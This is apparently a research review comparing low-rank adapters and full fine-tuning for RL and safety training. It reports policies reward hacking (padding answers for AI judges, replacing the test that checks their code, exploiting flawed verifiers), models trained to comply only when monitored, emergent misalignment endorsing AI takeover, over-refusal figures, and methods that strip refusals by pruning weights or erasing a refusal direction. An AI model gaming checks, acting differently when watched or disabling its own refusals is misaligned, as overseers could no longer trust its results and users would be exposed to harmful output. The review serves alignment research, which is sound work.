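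Another result in the paper seems to favour adapters. The fully fine-tuned policy scored only 1.4% on 60 problems from a recent maths competition, while a rank-16 adapter scored 10.0%, although their accuracies on the training distribution were almost equal. DoRA scored 11.0% on the same problems. The fully fine-tuned policy might have learned tricks that worked only on the training problems. If adapters did protect the policy from this, low rank was not the reason, because QuanTA scored 10.4% with updates that are built from small blocks of numbers and spread over many more directions than LoRA's.

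### Longer answers

AI judges often prefer long answers, so a policy can raise its reward by writing more. *Judging the Judges* offers the most direct comparison of how adapters and full fine-tuning respond to this temptation. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and tested it on 1,000 prompts:

| Policy | Score | Average length (characters) | Answers that hit the length limit |
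|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.266 | 1,610 | 4.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.296 | 3,869 | 42.9% |
| Rank-32 adapter | 0.295 | 1,629 | 1.4% |
| Full fine-tuning with a length penalty | 0.314 | 1,815 | 0.2% |

The adapter policy scored as well as the fully fine-tuned one, with answers less than half as long. The paper's text gives different lengths, 1,058 and 2,930 characters, but the ratio is similar. On these figures, low rank seems to protect against one kind of reward hacking without lowering the score.

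The scores are equal partly because the test cut answers off at about 4,000 characters. On a larger set of prompts with room for much longer answers, the fully fine-tuned policy scored 0.339. A policy trained with a different judge hit the limit on 97% of prompts and scored 0.208, worse than the untrained model, but it scored 0.322 when it had more room. The researchers don't report the adapter policy's score without the limit, so using an adapter could lower the score by more than 0.001.

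The adapter may also have stayed concise because it learned little. That would fit the adapter policies' scores, which were nearly identical under three rewards, whereas the fully fine-tuned policies' scores differed. A policy that hardly responds to the difference between a good reward and a worse one has probably not been trained hard enough to exploit either. All runs lasted 100 steps at the same learning rate, 0.000005, which normally suits full fine-tuning much better than adapters. The adapter policy's reward also rose more slowly during training.

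Sun and colleagues' adapters suggest that answers could still get longer at a low rank if training were stronger. At rank 8 and without a penalty, their policy's biographies grew from 121 to 218 tokens. For a team worried about length, the explicit penalty in *Judging the Judges* is a better choice than a low rank, since it kept answers nearly as short and gave a higher score.

### How little capacity an exploit needs

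Many exploits are a single habit that works on almost every prompt. To write longer answers, for example, a policy only has to make the end-of-response token less likely. A rank-1 update near the output can do this with an input direction that is present in nearly all of the model's internal vectors and an output direction that lowers the token's score. A real improvement in medical advice, however, would require different changes for different questions. An adapter of very low rank could therefore represent the exploit but not the improvement.

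In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer questions about the colours of objects. The model earned 1 point for a correct answer, plus 0.1 for each use of a word such as "actually", and it learned to use these extra words often. Adding one word to an answer takes almost no capacity, whatever the fine-tuning method.

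In a larger experiment, Ward and colleagues froze Qwen3-8B and added two sets of new neurons to each feed-forward layer. The model had to solve arithmetic puzzles in code, and it could cheat by replacing the test that checked its answer. When a monitor caught this cheating, only one designated set learned from the example. After training, the model cheated on up to 38% of puzzles with both sets active and on almost none when the researchers removed the designated set. The result shows that a small addition to a frozen model can contain nearly all of a learned exploit, although the new neurons are not low-rank adapters and the researchers designed the training to push the cheating into one set.

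A policy also needs very little feedback to learn to use an exploit consistently if it already uses it sometimes. In one experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a flawed automatic checker accepted 69.5% of a model's answers at the start, although only 30.5% were correct. After reinforcement learning on just 320 responses, the checker accepted 99.4% and only 2.2% were correct. If the checker gave one accept-or-reject verdict per response, it supplied at most 320 bits of information. By the estimate Thinking Machines use, a rank-1 adapter on every matrix of an 8-billion-parameter model could store nearly 20,000 times as much. More than half of the answers the checker accepted at the start were wrong, so training mainly had to make an existing behavior more common.

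Few experiments directly compare unwanted behaviour at several ranks. In *Training Natural Schemers* (2026), reinforcement learning taught models to comply only when monitored, and the effect was about equally strong at ranks 8, 16 and 32, with four seeds each. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which introduced the arithmetic puzzles that Ward and colleagues used, trained its larger models with rank-128 adapters and its smaller ones with full fine-tuning. Any difference in cheating between the two groups could therefore come from model size.

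An adapter with a high enough rank to learn the intended task can usually represent an exploit too. Even a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning when trained on maths with reinforcement learning, and solving varied maths problems is probably harder than most ways of cheating on them. A low rank might still block complicated exploits, such as those that need a different trick for each prompt.

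## Safety training done with adapters and with full fine-tuning

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can make it worse at other tasks. Huang and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, and called it the "safety tax". Teaching a model to reason tends to weaken the refusals it learned earlier, so developers often need a second round of safety training. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, tested whether adapters could restore the refusals without this loss.

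### Refusals in reasoning models

The experiments used three open models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, which had learned to reason from the output of DeepSeek-R1. The training data paired each harmful request with a one-line thought, "I should not answer this question!", and a refusal. Full fine-tuning ran for five passes through the data, while the adapters, which had rank 1 and covered only the feed-forward layers, trained for ten.

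The safety score came from another model, Llama Guard 3, which judged the responses to harmful requests from StrongREJECT, which has 310 requests, and BeaverTails, which covers 14 categories of harm. The reasoning tests were competition maths (AIME 2024), hard science questions (GPQA) and programming problems (HumanEval and MBPP).

Adapters and full fine-tuning both made all three models much safer. Full fine-tuning lowered the models' reasoning scores, but adapters barely changed them. With adapters, the 14-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower on code and the 8-billion-parameter model slightly lower on AIME, while the 7-billion-parameter model improved. The pattern was the same on both safety tests.

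Part of the drop in coding scores came from over-refusal. Xue and Mirzasoleiman report that the fully fine-tuned models often refused harmless programming problems. They suspect that earlier work missed this because its test software began each answer with a line introducing some code, which pushed the model past the refusal. A model that refuses a problem may still be able to solve it, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean worse reasoning. The training data contained only refusals, so a model that refused everything would have fitted it perfectly. A rank-1 adapter could probably represent that behavior too, but training evidently produced it much less often with adapters.

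The learning rate, which was 0.00005 for both methods, may explain why full fine-tuning reduced reasoning ability more than the adapters did. A shared rate usually puts adapters at a disadvantage, but they still learned to refuse, so the rate was more likely too high for full fine-tuning. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, also trained their adapters at 0.00005, but they fully fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters at 0.000003, about a seventeenth of that rate. Full fine-tuning at a similarly low rate might have preserved more of the reasoning models' ability. The experiment shows that rank-1 adapters can largely avoid the safety tax, but it leaves open whether full fine-tuning has to cause it.

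### Why rank 1 was enough

In the 14-billion-parameter model, the updates from full fine-tuning had stable ranks of about 40 to 100 in most layers. The best rank-1 approximation of an update captures a share of its squared size equal to 1 divided by its stable rank, which is only about 1% to 2.5% for these updates. Training with rank-1 adapters still made the model about as safe as full fine-tuning did, so it must have reached a different solution. The high stable rank after full fine-tuning therefore did not mean that the task needed a high rank.

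Xue and Mirzasoleiman compared ranks by saving the model after each of the ten training passes and keeping the versions that no other version beat on both safety and reasoning. Rank 1 gave the best trade-off on AIME and close to the best on GPQA. Its lead on AIME is weak evidence because the test has only 30 problems, and with eight attempts at each, chance can move a score by about 3 points. A safer conclusion is that higher ranks brought no visible benefit.

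They then looked for the smallest set of matrices that needed adapters. In the Qwen design, each feed-forward layer has three matrices. The "up" and "gate" projections each turn the internal vector into a longer one, and the "down" projection turns their combined result back to the original length. Rank-1 adapters on the up projections alone generally matched adapters on all three matrices, and did better on the coding tests. Adapters on only the gate or only the down projections did worse. Adding adapters to the attention matrices made little difference.

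Adapters on the up projections of 16 of the model's 48 layers (17 to 32) matched adapters on every layer for maths and science and fell slightly behind on code. Adapters on early or late layers gave a clearly worse trade-off. This fits earlier evidence that refusals in chat models depend heavily on a single direction in the middle layers' internal vectors. The 16 adapters have about 300,000 trainable parameters in total, so this model needs roughly that many or fewer to learn plain refusals. Xue and Mirzasoleiman ran these tests on only one model, so the best layers may differ in other models.

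The researchers also checked whether adapters interfere less with the original weights. Rank-4 adapter updates overlapped less with the original matrices than full fine-tuning updates did, though often only slightly. Removing the part of the adapter's update along each matrix's 64 strongest directions weakened refusals, but scaling up the remaining part restored them. For AIME and GPQA, the best resulting model beat the ordinary adapter on both safety and reasoning. It did slightly worse on HumanEval, so reducing interference helps at most a little.

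### A regression model of the safety tax

Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain their results with a linear model that already has a base skill, which stands for reasoning, and then learns a safety task. The two tasks use perpendicular sets of input directions. Inputs for the safety task also contain weak random noise in every direction that the task doesn't use. The loss on the safety task is then

loss = s² × (error in the safety directions)² + σ² × (size of the weights in all other directions)²

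where s is the strength of the signal and σ the strength of the noise. The second term is there because weights that respond to noise add errors. But those weights also contain the whole base skill. Full fine-tuning can bring both terms to zero, so if it runs to the end it learns the safety task perfectly and erases the base skill.

An adapter cannot do both completely. If the safety signal is strong enough, the best adapter of rank r uses its rank on the safety task first and spends whatever is left on erasing the base skill, starting with the strongest direction. Let C be the loss of a model that always outputs zero. Then

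safety loss ≥ C × (1 − r / k_safety)

base loss ≤ C × (r − r_safety) / k_base

where r_safety is the rank of the matrix that solves the safety task, and k_safety and k_base are the stable ranks of the matrices that solve the two tasks. The second bound also has a small extra term, and it applies when r is at least r_safety.

Suppose the safety task has rank 1 and the base skill has a stable rank of 100. A rank-8 adapter has 7 more directions than the safety task needs, so the base loss is at most 7% of C. If the base skill's stable rank is only 10, the bound rises to 70%. In simulations with a safety task of stable rank 1.2, a wide range of adapter ranks kept both losses low when the base skill's stable rank was 118.5. The range was narrow when the base skill's stable rank was 15.5, and no adapter rank kept both losses low when it was 1.2.

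These bounds are hard to apply to a real model because nobody has measured the stable rank of "reasoning" or "refusal" as a task. The stable ranks of the full fine-tuning updates cannot be used instead. With k_safety = 40, the first bound implies that a rank-1 adapter would leave at least 97.5% of the loss, but the real rank-1 adapters learned to refuse.

The theorem about full fine-tuning also assumes that training does not stop early. In this model, gradient descent learns the safety task at a speed proportional to s² and forgets the base skill at a speed proportional to σ². If the noise σ is a tenth as strong as the signal s, forgetting is a hundred times slower than learning. Full fine-tuning that stopped soon after learning the safety task would then keep nearly all of the base skill. The model is therefore about as good an argument for shorter or gentler full fine-tuning as it is for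 adapters.

### An instruction-tuned model

Adapters lost their advantage and no longer gave a good trade-off between safety and usefulness when Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained refusals into Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small instruction-following model that does not write out long reasoning. They measured usefulness on three language-understanding tests and safety on StrongREJECT.

They suggest that following instructions is a simpler skill than reasoning, with fewer dimensions, so spare rank damages it more. This fits the theory, but any of three other differences could have caused the failure. The model was about a fifth to a tenth the size of the others, it came from an older model family, and the tests of usefulness were different.

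Results from a larger instruction-tuned model make the explanation less convincing. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) compared full fine-tuning with adapters on models including the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. Full fine-tuning on refusals alone protected models against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) but severely damaged general performance. Adding general data reduced safety in some cases. Adapters trained only on refusals brought the attack success rate close to zero, even on kinds of jailbreak absent from the training data, with little effect on general performance. Adapters therefore do not fail on instruction-tuned models as a class, although they might on very small ones.

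### Refusals under attack

Xue and Mirzasoleiman left out jailbreaks because they consider them a problem for other defences, such as input filters. Their safety scores measure only whether a model refuses plainly harmful requests. A rank-1 adapter could score well by learning to refuse requests that look dangerous, but fail when someone disguises a harmful one.

Coalson and Hong did include attacks. Their starting point is that many chat models stop refusing when an attacker suppresses one direction in their internal vectors. They train the model to refuse in several independent ways, over ten rounds. Each round has three steps:

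1. Search for a direction in the internal vectors that controls refusal.
2. Block that direction, along with all the directions from earlier rounds, whenever the model reads a harmful request.
3. Train the model to refuse anyway, while keeping its responses to harmless requests close to the original ones.

They ran this procedure on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B with full fine-tuning and with rank-128 adapters on all the large matrices. The adapters had about 5% as many parameters as the model. The two methods' attack success rates, averaged over four kinds of attack, were within about 0.6 percentage points of each other. Their accuracy on general tests was equally close. This is one of the fairer comparisons in safety training, because each method had its own learning rate and the adapters covered the feed-forward layers.

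With full fine-tuning, the four attacks succeeded 0.6% of the time on Llama and 1.4% on Gemma, down from 10% and 50% before the training. An adapter that was 0.6 points worse on Llama would let through twice as many attacks. But each attack used about 200 harmful requests, so a difference that small could easily be chance, and it is minor compared with the improvement over the original models.

The average also leaves out FlipAttack, which reverses the order of the words in a request and asks the model to decode it. It was the most successful attack against the fully fine-tuned Gemma model, working 21.5% of the time. Coalson and Hong did not include it in the adapter comparison, so the two methods might differ more in the worst case than on average.

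The models trained with adapters also answered more harmless requests. On Llama, compliance was 97.2% with the adapter and 95.2% with full fine-tuning. On Gemma, it was 94.4% and 86.1%. These figures weight a set of 1,000 ordinary requests and a set of 50 that only sound dangerous equally, so most of the gain on Gemma must come from about eight of those 50. The gain is consistent with the reasoning models' results, where full fine-tuning also caused more over-refusal, but the sample is small.

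Coalson and Hong trained two more models only with adapters. The average success rate across their six attacks fell from 28.5% to 1.1% for Qwen2.5-14B and from 46.0% to 1.9% for IBM's Granite 4.1 8B. They also tried a harder attack, in which the attacker writes the first few words of a compliant answer and the model continues from there. The adapter-trained Qwen model complied at most 5.5% of the time, while the fully fine-tuned Llama model complied more than 80% of the time. The models differ in too many ways for this comparison to show that adapters work better, but it does show that an adapter can produce refusals that survive such an attack.

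Coalson and Hong tried no rank below 128, which is far above rank 1. Their models had all learned to refuse before the experiment, so the adapters only had to strengthen refusals. A method that builds several independent ways to refuse could need a higher rank than one that trains plain refusals. The evidence that rank 1 is enough and the evidence that adapters resist attacks come from different experiments, so together they don't show that rank-1 adapters resist attacks.

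### Broad misbehaviour from a rank-1 adapter

Experiments on emergent misalignment show that a low-rank update can have a broad effect. Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered emergent misalignment when they fine-tuned models to write code with hidden security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, including some that endorsed AI taking control of humanity. Turner and colleagues (2025) reproduced this with a single rank-1 adapter, which changes one weight matrix in one direction.

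Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) re-examined this result in *An Emergent Mirage*. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, using either a single rank-1 adapter or rank-32 adapters throughout the model. They asked each model eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and had an AI judge identify coherent but harmful answers. Both set-ups produced broad misbehaviour. The rank-1 adapter had a large scaling constant (α = 256), so its one direction could still change the model substantially.

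After training the model on about 40 examples of good advice, Rao and colleagues could make it misbehave again once they matched the lengths of the good and bad answers. The examples had at first seemed to correct the model and protect it from later bad advice, but the good answers were then much longer than the bad ones. Rao and colleagues also found no reliable sign of the sudden change inside the adapter that Turner and colleagues had reported at the point where misbehaviour begins.

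The misaligned models' scores on StrongREJECT did not change much, because the models gave bad answers to harmless questions without becoming much more willing to answer harmful ones. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used StrongREJECT as their main safety test. A good score on it shows that an adapter has taught a model to refuse, but a model with the same score could still give dangerous financial advice.

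### When a lower rank has a broader effect

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B with adapters of different ranks on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then asked it the eight harmless questions. The first column of results gives coherent, harmful answers as a share of all answers. The second excludes answers that were code or incoherent.

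| Training | Share of all answers | Share of coherent prose answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| Rank 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% |
| Rank 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| Rank 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.3% | at most 1.6% |

The misbehaviour spread more widely at lower ranks, but the rank-1 model wrote insecure code, the behaviour it was trained on, less often than the rank-64 model (1.4% against 5.4%). Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank adapter lacks the capacity to learn exactly when and how to write flawed code. They propose that training instead strengthens the model's existing general tendency to misbehave, because this also makes flawed code somewhat more likely.

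If safety training works the same way, a low rank could make good behaviour generalise more widely too, but it could also turn training to refuse specific requests into a general reluctance to help. There is no sign of that reluctance yet. In the refusal experiments, models trained with adapters refused fewer harmless requests than fully fine-tuned models did.

The trend with rank seems to depend on the model and the data. In the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, the rate of misbehaviour stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. When Drake and Eberstadt trained the 32-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice instead of insecure code, full fine-tuning itself produced harmful answers 22% of the time. The learning rate could also matter, because in the main comparison the adapters' rate was only half that of full fine-tuning. But Drake and Eberstadt tried several learning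 rates for full fine-tuning on insecure code, and misbehaviour stayed rare at all of them.

The training data also affect how far misbehaviour spreads. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the original model's internal vectors to measure how far 822 prompts lay from the training data. Prompts further away tended to draw less harmful answers after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Changing only the format of the training data, for example by rewriting medical advice as code, cut the rate of misbehaviour by about half on average.

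Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, separated the topic of a request from the task. They trained adapters on bad answers from one topic (medicine, finance or sport) and one task (advice, tutoring, critique or summarising), then tested all 12 combinations. Misbehaviour spread easily to other topics but less so to other tasks. A team that trains a model to give safe medical advice and tests it only on financial advice would therefore be checking the easier kind of generalisation.

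Good behaviour spread even more widely. When Askin and colleagues trained the misaligned models on good answers from any single combination, misbehaviour usually fell to almost zero. But the models had already had extensive safety training before the experiment, so the adapters may have only restored behaviour the models had already learned. Teaching it for the first time could take more data or a higher rank.

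### Behaviour that refusal tests miss

Developers also want safety training to make models honest, keep them safe over long conversations and stop them from taking harmful shortcuts in tasks that last for hours. No published study appears to have trained models to behave in these ways at several adapter ranks and compared the results with full fine-tuning. *Training Natural Schemers* comes closest, but it compared ranks on an unwanted behaviour. A model may also need more capacity to stay honest across many situations than to follow one rule about when to comply.

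## Where safety training sits in weights and outputs

Researchers who inspected several safety-trained chat models found that most of the training's effect appeared in the first few words of a response, and that they could switch off refusals by altering a small share of the weights. The models in the best-known studies almost certainly learned to refuse through full fine-tuning, so a rank limit cannot explain these findings, although a low-rank adapter might be expected to produce similar ones.

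### The first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, both with 7 billion parameters, with the base models they came from. They took 330 harmful requests and had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo answer each one. They then fed the harmful answers to both models token by token and measured how far apart the models' predictions were. At position k, the measure is

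KL(k) = sum over all tokens v of p_chat(v) × log( p_chat(v) / p_base(v) )

where both models have read the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer.

Suppose a model can only refuse or comply. If the chat model gives refusal a 99% chance at the first token and the base model gives it 10%, the divergence is 2.2. If the two models give it 10% and 5% at a later token, the divergence is only 0.02. The divergence between the real models dropped in a similar way once a harmful answer was under way, because the chat model then predicted the next words much as the base model did. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

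Some of the early difference may be unrelated to safety, because the comparison captures everything chat training changed. For example, chat models learn to open ordinary answers with stock phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!"

In another test, which isolates refusals better, they gave harmful requests to base models and wrote the first words of the response for them. Without an opening, Llama 2 gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time and Gemma 85.4%. With the opening "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. Even the least effective of the five openings lowered them to 16.4% and 14.1%. The base models had evidently learned from ordinary text that a refusal follows such words. The Llama 2 chat model starts with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of these requests, so learning to produce those openings could account for most of its safety on plainly worded requests.

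The weakness of this shortcut is clear if the probability of a harmful answer is split in two:

P(harmful answer) = P(its first token) × P(the rest, given the first token)

If training lowers the probability of a harmful answer's first token from 0.9 to 0.001 and leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at 0.8, the probability of the whole answer falls from 0.72 to 0.0008. An attacker who can write the first token still gets the harmful answer 80% of the time. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the Llama 2 chat model continued with harmful content in 42.1% of cases.

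Safety training also seems to affect mostly a small set of tokens. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B respond to harmful questions and compared its probability for every possible next token with the base model's. They averaged the gaps over all positions and called the 50 tokens with the largest average gaps "safety tokens". The top ten include "I", "cannot", "but" and a comma.

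Wang and colleagues then changed the scores of these safety tokens in Qwen2.5-7B as it responded to harmful prompts. Raising the scores cut the attack success rate from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising those of 50 random tokens left it at 35.0%. Blocking the safety tokens completely raised it only to 41.5%. They conclude that safe behaviour depends strongly on these tokens, but the blocking result suggests that the model can usually avoid a harmful answer without them. The reported rates are all multiples of 0.5%, which suggests a test of about 200 prompts, and with that few the 8-point rise could be chance. A model pushed towards "I" and "cannot" at every step would probably refuse harmless requests too, which makes the large effect of raising the scores less surprising.

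### Making the effect deeper

Qi and colleagues attribute the shallowness to the training data and objective. People who write example refusals refuse from the start, rather than beginning with bomb-making instructions and then refusing. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded only for responses it writes itself. Once it nearly always opens with a refusal, it gets almost no training in recovering from a harmful opening.

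Their remedy was to write the missing examples. They took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and trained the Llama 2 chat model to produce the refusal. Half the time the refusal came at the start, and half the time it came after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They mixed in ordinary instructions with the original model's own answers, to preserve its usefulness. The divergence from the base model then rose substantially at later tokens. These are the attack success rates before and after, in percent:

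| Attack | Original chat model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| First 10 tokens supplied | 51.5 | 2.9 |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Optimised text added to the request | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Many sampling settings tried, worst answer kept | 54.9 | 11.3 |

The first three attacks closely resemble the new training examples, so the model may have learned to handle only that format. The improvement on the last two, which don't resemble those examples, is better evidence of a general effect, although optimised text still succeeded about half as often as before. The chat model's win rate in a standard comparison with an older OpenAI model fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The deeper model remained vulnerable to further fine-tuning on harmful examples.

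Ordinary training may also neglect later tokens for a mathematical reason. In supervised fine-tuning, the gradient on the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If a base model gives the first word of a refusal a 5% chance, 1 − p is 0.95. After "I cannot fulfill", it might give the next word a 98% chance, so 1 − p is only 0.02. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that if a response tends to continue as it began, the gradients at late positions are small, whatever the training objective. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also finds that supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation concentrate on early tokens, though it attributes this partly to those tokens' influence on all later predictions.

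These arguments apply to both adapters and full fine-tuning. An adapter learns from the same gradient as full fine-tuning, multiplied by one of the adapter's own matrices, so a weak signal at late tokens stays weak in both.

Changing the training can strengthen the effect at later tokens without special recovery examples. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tests a staged curriculum, in which training follows a planned sequence, and measures how strongly the trained model suppresses each token of an unsafe response:

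suppression = log p_before(token) − log p_after(token)

Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression rose from 3.3 with the baseline training to 9.0 with the curriculum. A suppression of 3.3 means the trained model gives an unsafe token about 1/27 of its earlier probability, and 9.0 means about 1/8,100. The model trained with the curriculum also resisted supplied openings better.

In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) accept that the opening of a model's output controls the rest, so they have the model begin with a short assessment of what the user wants and a decision to comply or refuse, before each reply. They trained it by reinforcement learning on conversations in which an attacker spreads a harmful request over several turns. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 if the decision in the last turn is correct, given whether the conversation is known to be harmful, and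 the model also writes a reply.

Across five tests of such conversations, an average of 59.9% of the original Llama-3.1-8B's replies were safe. The new format alone raised this to 66.3%, and adding training raised it to 90.4%. Wrongful refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, rose from 10.0% to 20.4%.

Ma and colleagues also measured the per-token divergence between the trained and untrained models, both using the new format. This isolates the effect of training better than comparing a chat model with a base model. The divergence was spread over the whole assessment, peaked near the decision and faded as the reply went on. The effect therefore covers many more tokens than a refusal opening does, but it still comes mostly before the reply. Overwriting the decision made replies safer in some cases and less safe in others, so an attacker who can write the model's decision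 may still be able to get an unsafe reply.

### Safety-critical weights

A model's outputs do not show which weights produce its refusals. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) searched Llama 2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters for parts of the weights that matter for refusing but not for general ability.

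They first did this for individual weights. They estimated how much the loss on a set of refusals would change if a weight were zero, and repeated the estimate for answers to ordinary instructions. They classed a weight as safety-critical if it ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary answers. Setting fewer than 3% of the weights to zero in the 7-billion-parameter model pushed the attack success rate close to 100%.

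To separate safety directions from general-skill directions, they used three steps for each weight matrix:

1. Run the model on refusals, record the matrix's outputs and find the directions that account for most of them.
2. Do the same with answers to ordinary instructions.
3. Take the refusal directions, subtract any part that the ordinary directions also cover, and remove what is left from the matrix.

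If the main refusal direction were (0.8, 0.6) and the main ordinary direction (1, 0), only the part (0, 0.6) would go. In symbols, the part removed is

ΔW = (I − Π_u) Π_s W

where Π_s keeps the main refusal directions of an output and I − Π_u deletes the main ordinary ones.

Removing fewer than 100 of 4,096 directions per matrix, or about 2.5%, disabled refusals in most cases. In one example, Wei and colleagues used only the top 6 refusal directions and protected the top 96 ordinary ones. The edited model complied with 71% of plainly worded harmful requests, and with over 90% under two kinds of attack. Its average accuracy on six general tests stayed at 58%.

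Without the separation step, removing the single strongest refusal direction cut accuracy on the general tests to 38%, about what guessing would give. The strongest directions for writing a refusal are apparently also needed for writing anything else. The safety and ordinary directions overlapped less in the feed-forward layers than in the attention layers, which may help explain why Xue and Mirzasoleiman could train refusals with adapters on the feed-forward layers alone.

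The result for individual weights is less clear than the result for directions. Wei and colleagues required general accuracy to stay above 50%, so a model could lose up to 8 of the about 20 points by which it originally beat guessing. They also counted an attack as successful if the response lacked standard refusal phrases, so some successes may have been useless answers.

More importantly, this method examines the finished weights, not the change safety training made to them. The 3% and 2.5% figures measure how little must be removed to disable refusals. Safety training could have changed every weight in the model and still left refusals dependent on a part that small.

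With an update of rank 6 or less in each matrix, the edit turns Llama 2 Chat from a model that refuses harmful requests into one that mostly complies. Reversing the edit takes an update of the same rank and restores the original model exactly. A rank-6 adapter could therefore give the edited model all of Llama 2 Chat's refusals, if training found the right update. This argument doesn't extend to the base model, because the edited model keeps everything else that chat training taught it, probably including much of what it needs to recognise a harmful request.

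Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, used synthetic data and three training methods to study how safety fine-tuning changes a model. They found that it changed the feed-forward weights only slightly, in a way that moved unsafe inputs towards directions that the weights map to zero. Jailbreaks worked because their internal vectors were more like those of safe inputs. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) found that an earlier explanation of direct preference optimisation, that it makes a model less toxic by reducing the activation of a few neurons, was incomplete.

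### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found an even smaller point of failure in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They averaged a model's internal vectors over harmful prompts and over harmless ones, and took the difference as a direction r of length 1. Adding r to the internal vectors made the model refuse harmless requests. Erasing it stopped most refusals of harmful ones:

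x′ = x − (r · x) r

An editor can get the same effect permanently by changing each matrix that writes to these vectors:

W′ = W − r rᵀ W

The second term has rank 1, so a rank-1 adapter on each of these matrices could restore all the refusals that the edit removed, by the same reasoning as for the rank-6 edit.

Later work suggests there may be more than one such direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports regions with up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, requests with missing information and tasks the model cannot do. These directions were related but distinct, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6.

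Adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused, and mostly changed the style of the refusal. The directions differed more when erased. Without the safety direction, refusals of harmful requests collapsed, but the model still declined about 30% to 50% of the requests it should decline for other reasons. Joad and colleagues could broadly suppress all kinds of refusal by erasing one direction built from a mixture of the 11. A single direction can therefore control refusals well without fully describing them.

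Refusing is also separate from recognising harm. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, describes work by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models also recognise harm deep into a response, even if safety training has only a shallow effect on their outputs. The researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful answer and read the model's internal vector there. The further the answer had gone, the more clearly this vector distinguished harmful from harmless content.

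*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) presents the strongest challenge to a separable safety region. They used five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each, they subtracted the base model's weights from the chat model's and found the strongest directions in the difference. If these directions were specific to safety, they should matter much more for harmful than for useful fine-tuning.

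The researchers fine-tuned the models on maths problems or on harmful answers, then kept only the part of each update that lay in those directions. This part increased maths ability after maths training, and harmfulness after harmful training, more than the part that lay in the same number of random directions. The directions had a strong effect on behaviour, but the effect was not specific to safety. Removing them from an update trained on both maths problems and harmful answers lowered maths ability as well as harmfulness. The updates from maths and harmful training also overlapped more with each other than either did with the change made by chat training. The results were the same when the safety training used only direct preference optimisation.

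This conflicts less with the earlier findings than it may seem, because Wei and colleagues subtracted general-skill directions before editing, while Ponkshe and colleagues used the strongest directions of the whole update. A small part of the model can control refusals even if the model learns to refuse using the same directions as everything else.

Ponkshe and colleagues also found no distinct safety region in the internal vectors, but their test could easily miss a single direction. It measures how much the main directions for two sets of prompts overlap. If each set has 100 main directions and the two sets share 99, the overlap is 99%, even if the one that differs determines whether the model refuses.

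### Low rank and shallow effects

These studies measure three different things that are easy to confuse:

- A behaviour is low-rank if a few directions in the model's internal vectors control it.
- A weight update is low-rank if it changes each matrix in only a few directions.
- An effect on outputs is shallow if it falls mainly on the first few tokens of a response.

A rank-1 adapter can have a shallow or a deep effect, depending on its input direction. The adapter adds b(a · x) to the output for an internal vector x, where a is its input direction and b is its output direction. Suppose b makes a refusal more likely. If a matches a feature that is present only just before the response begins, the adapter acts on the first token and the effect is shallow. If a matches a feature that is present throughout a harmful answer, the adapter acts on every token and the effect is deep.

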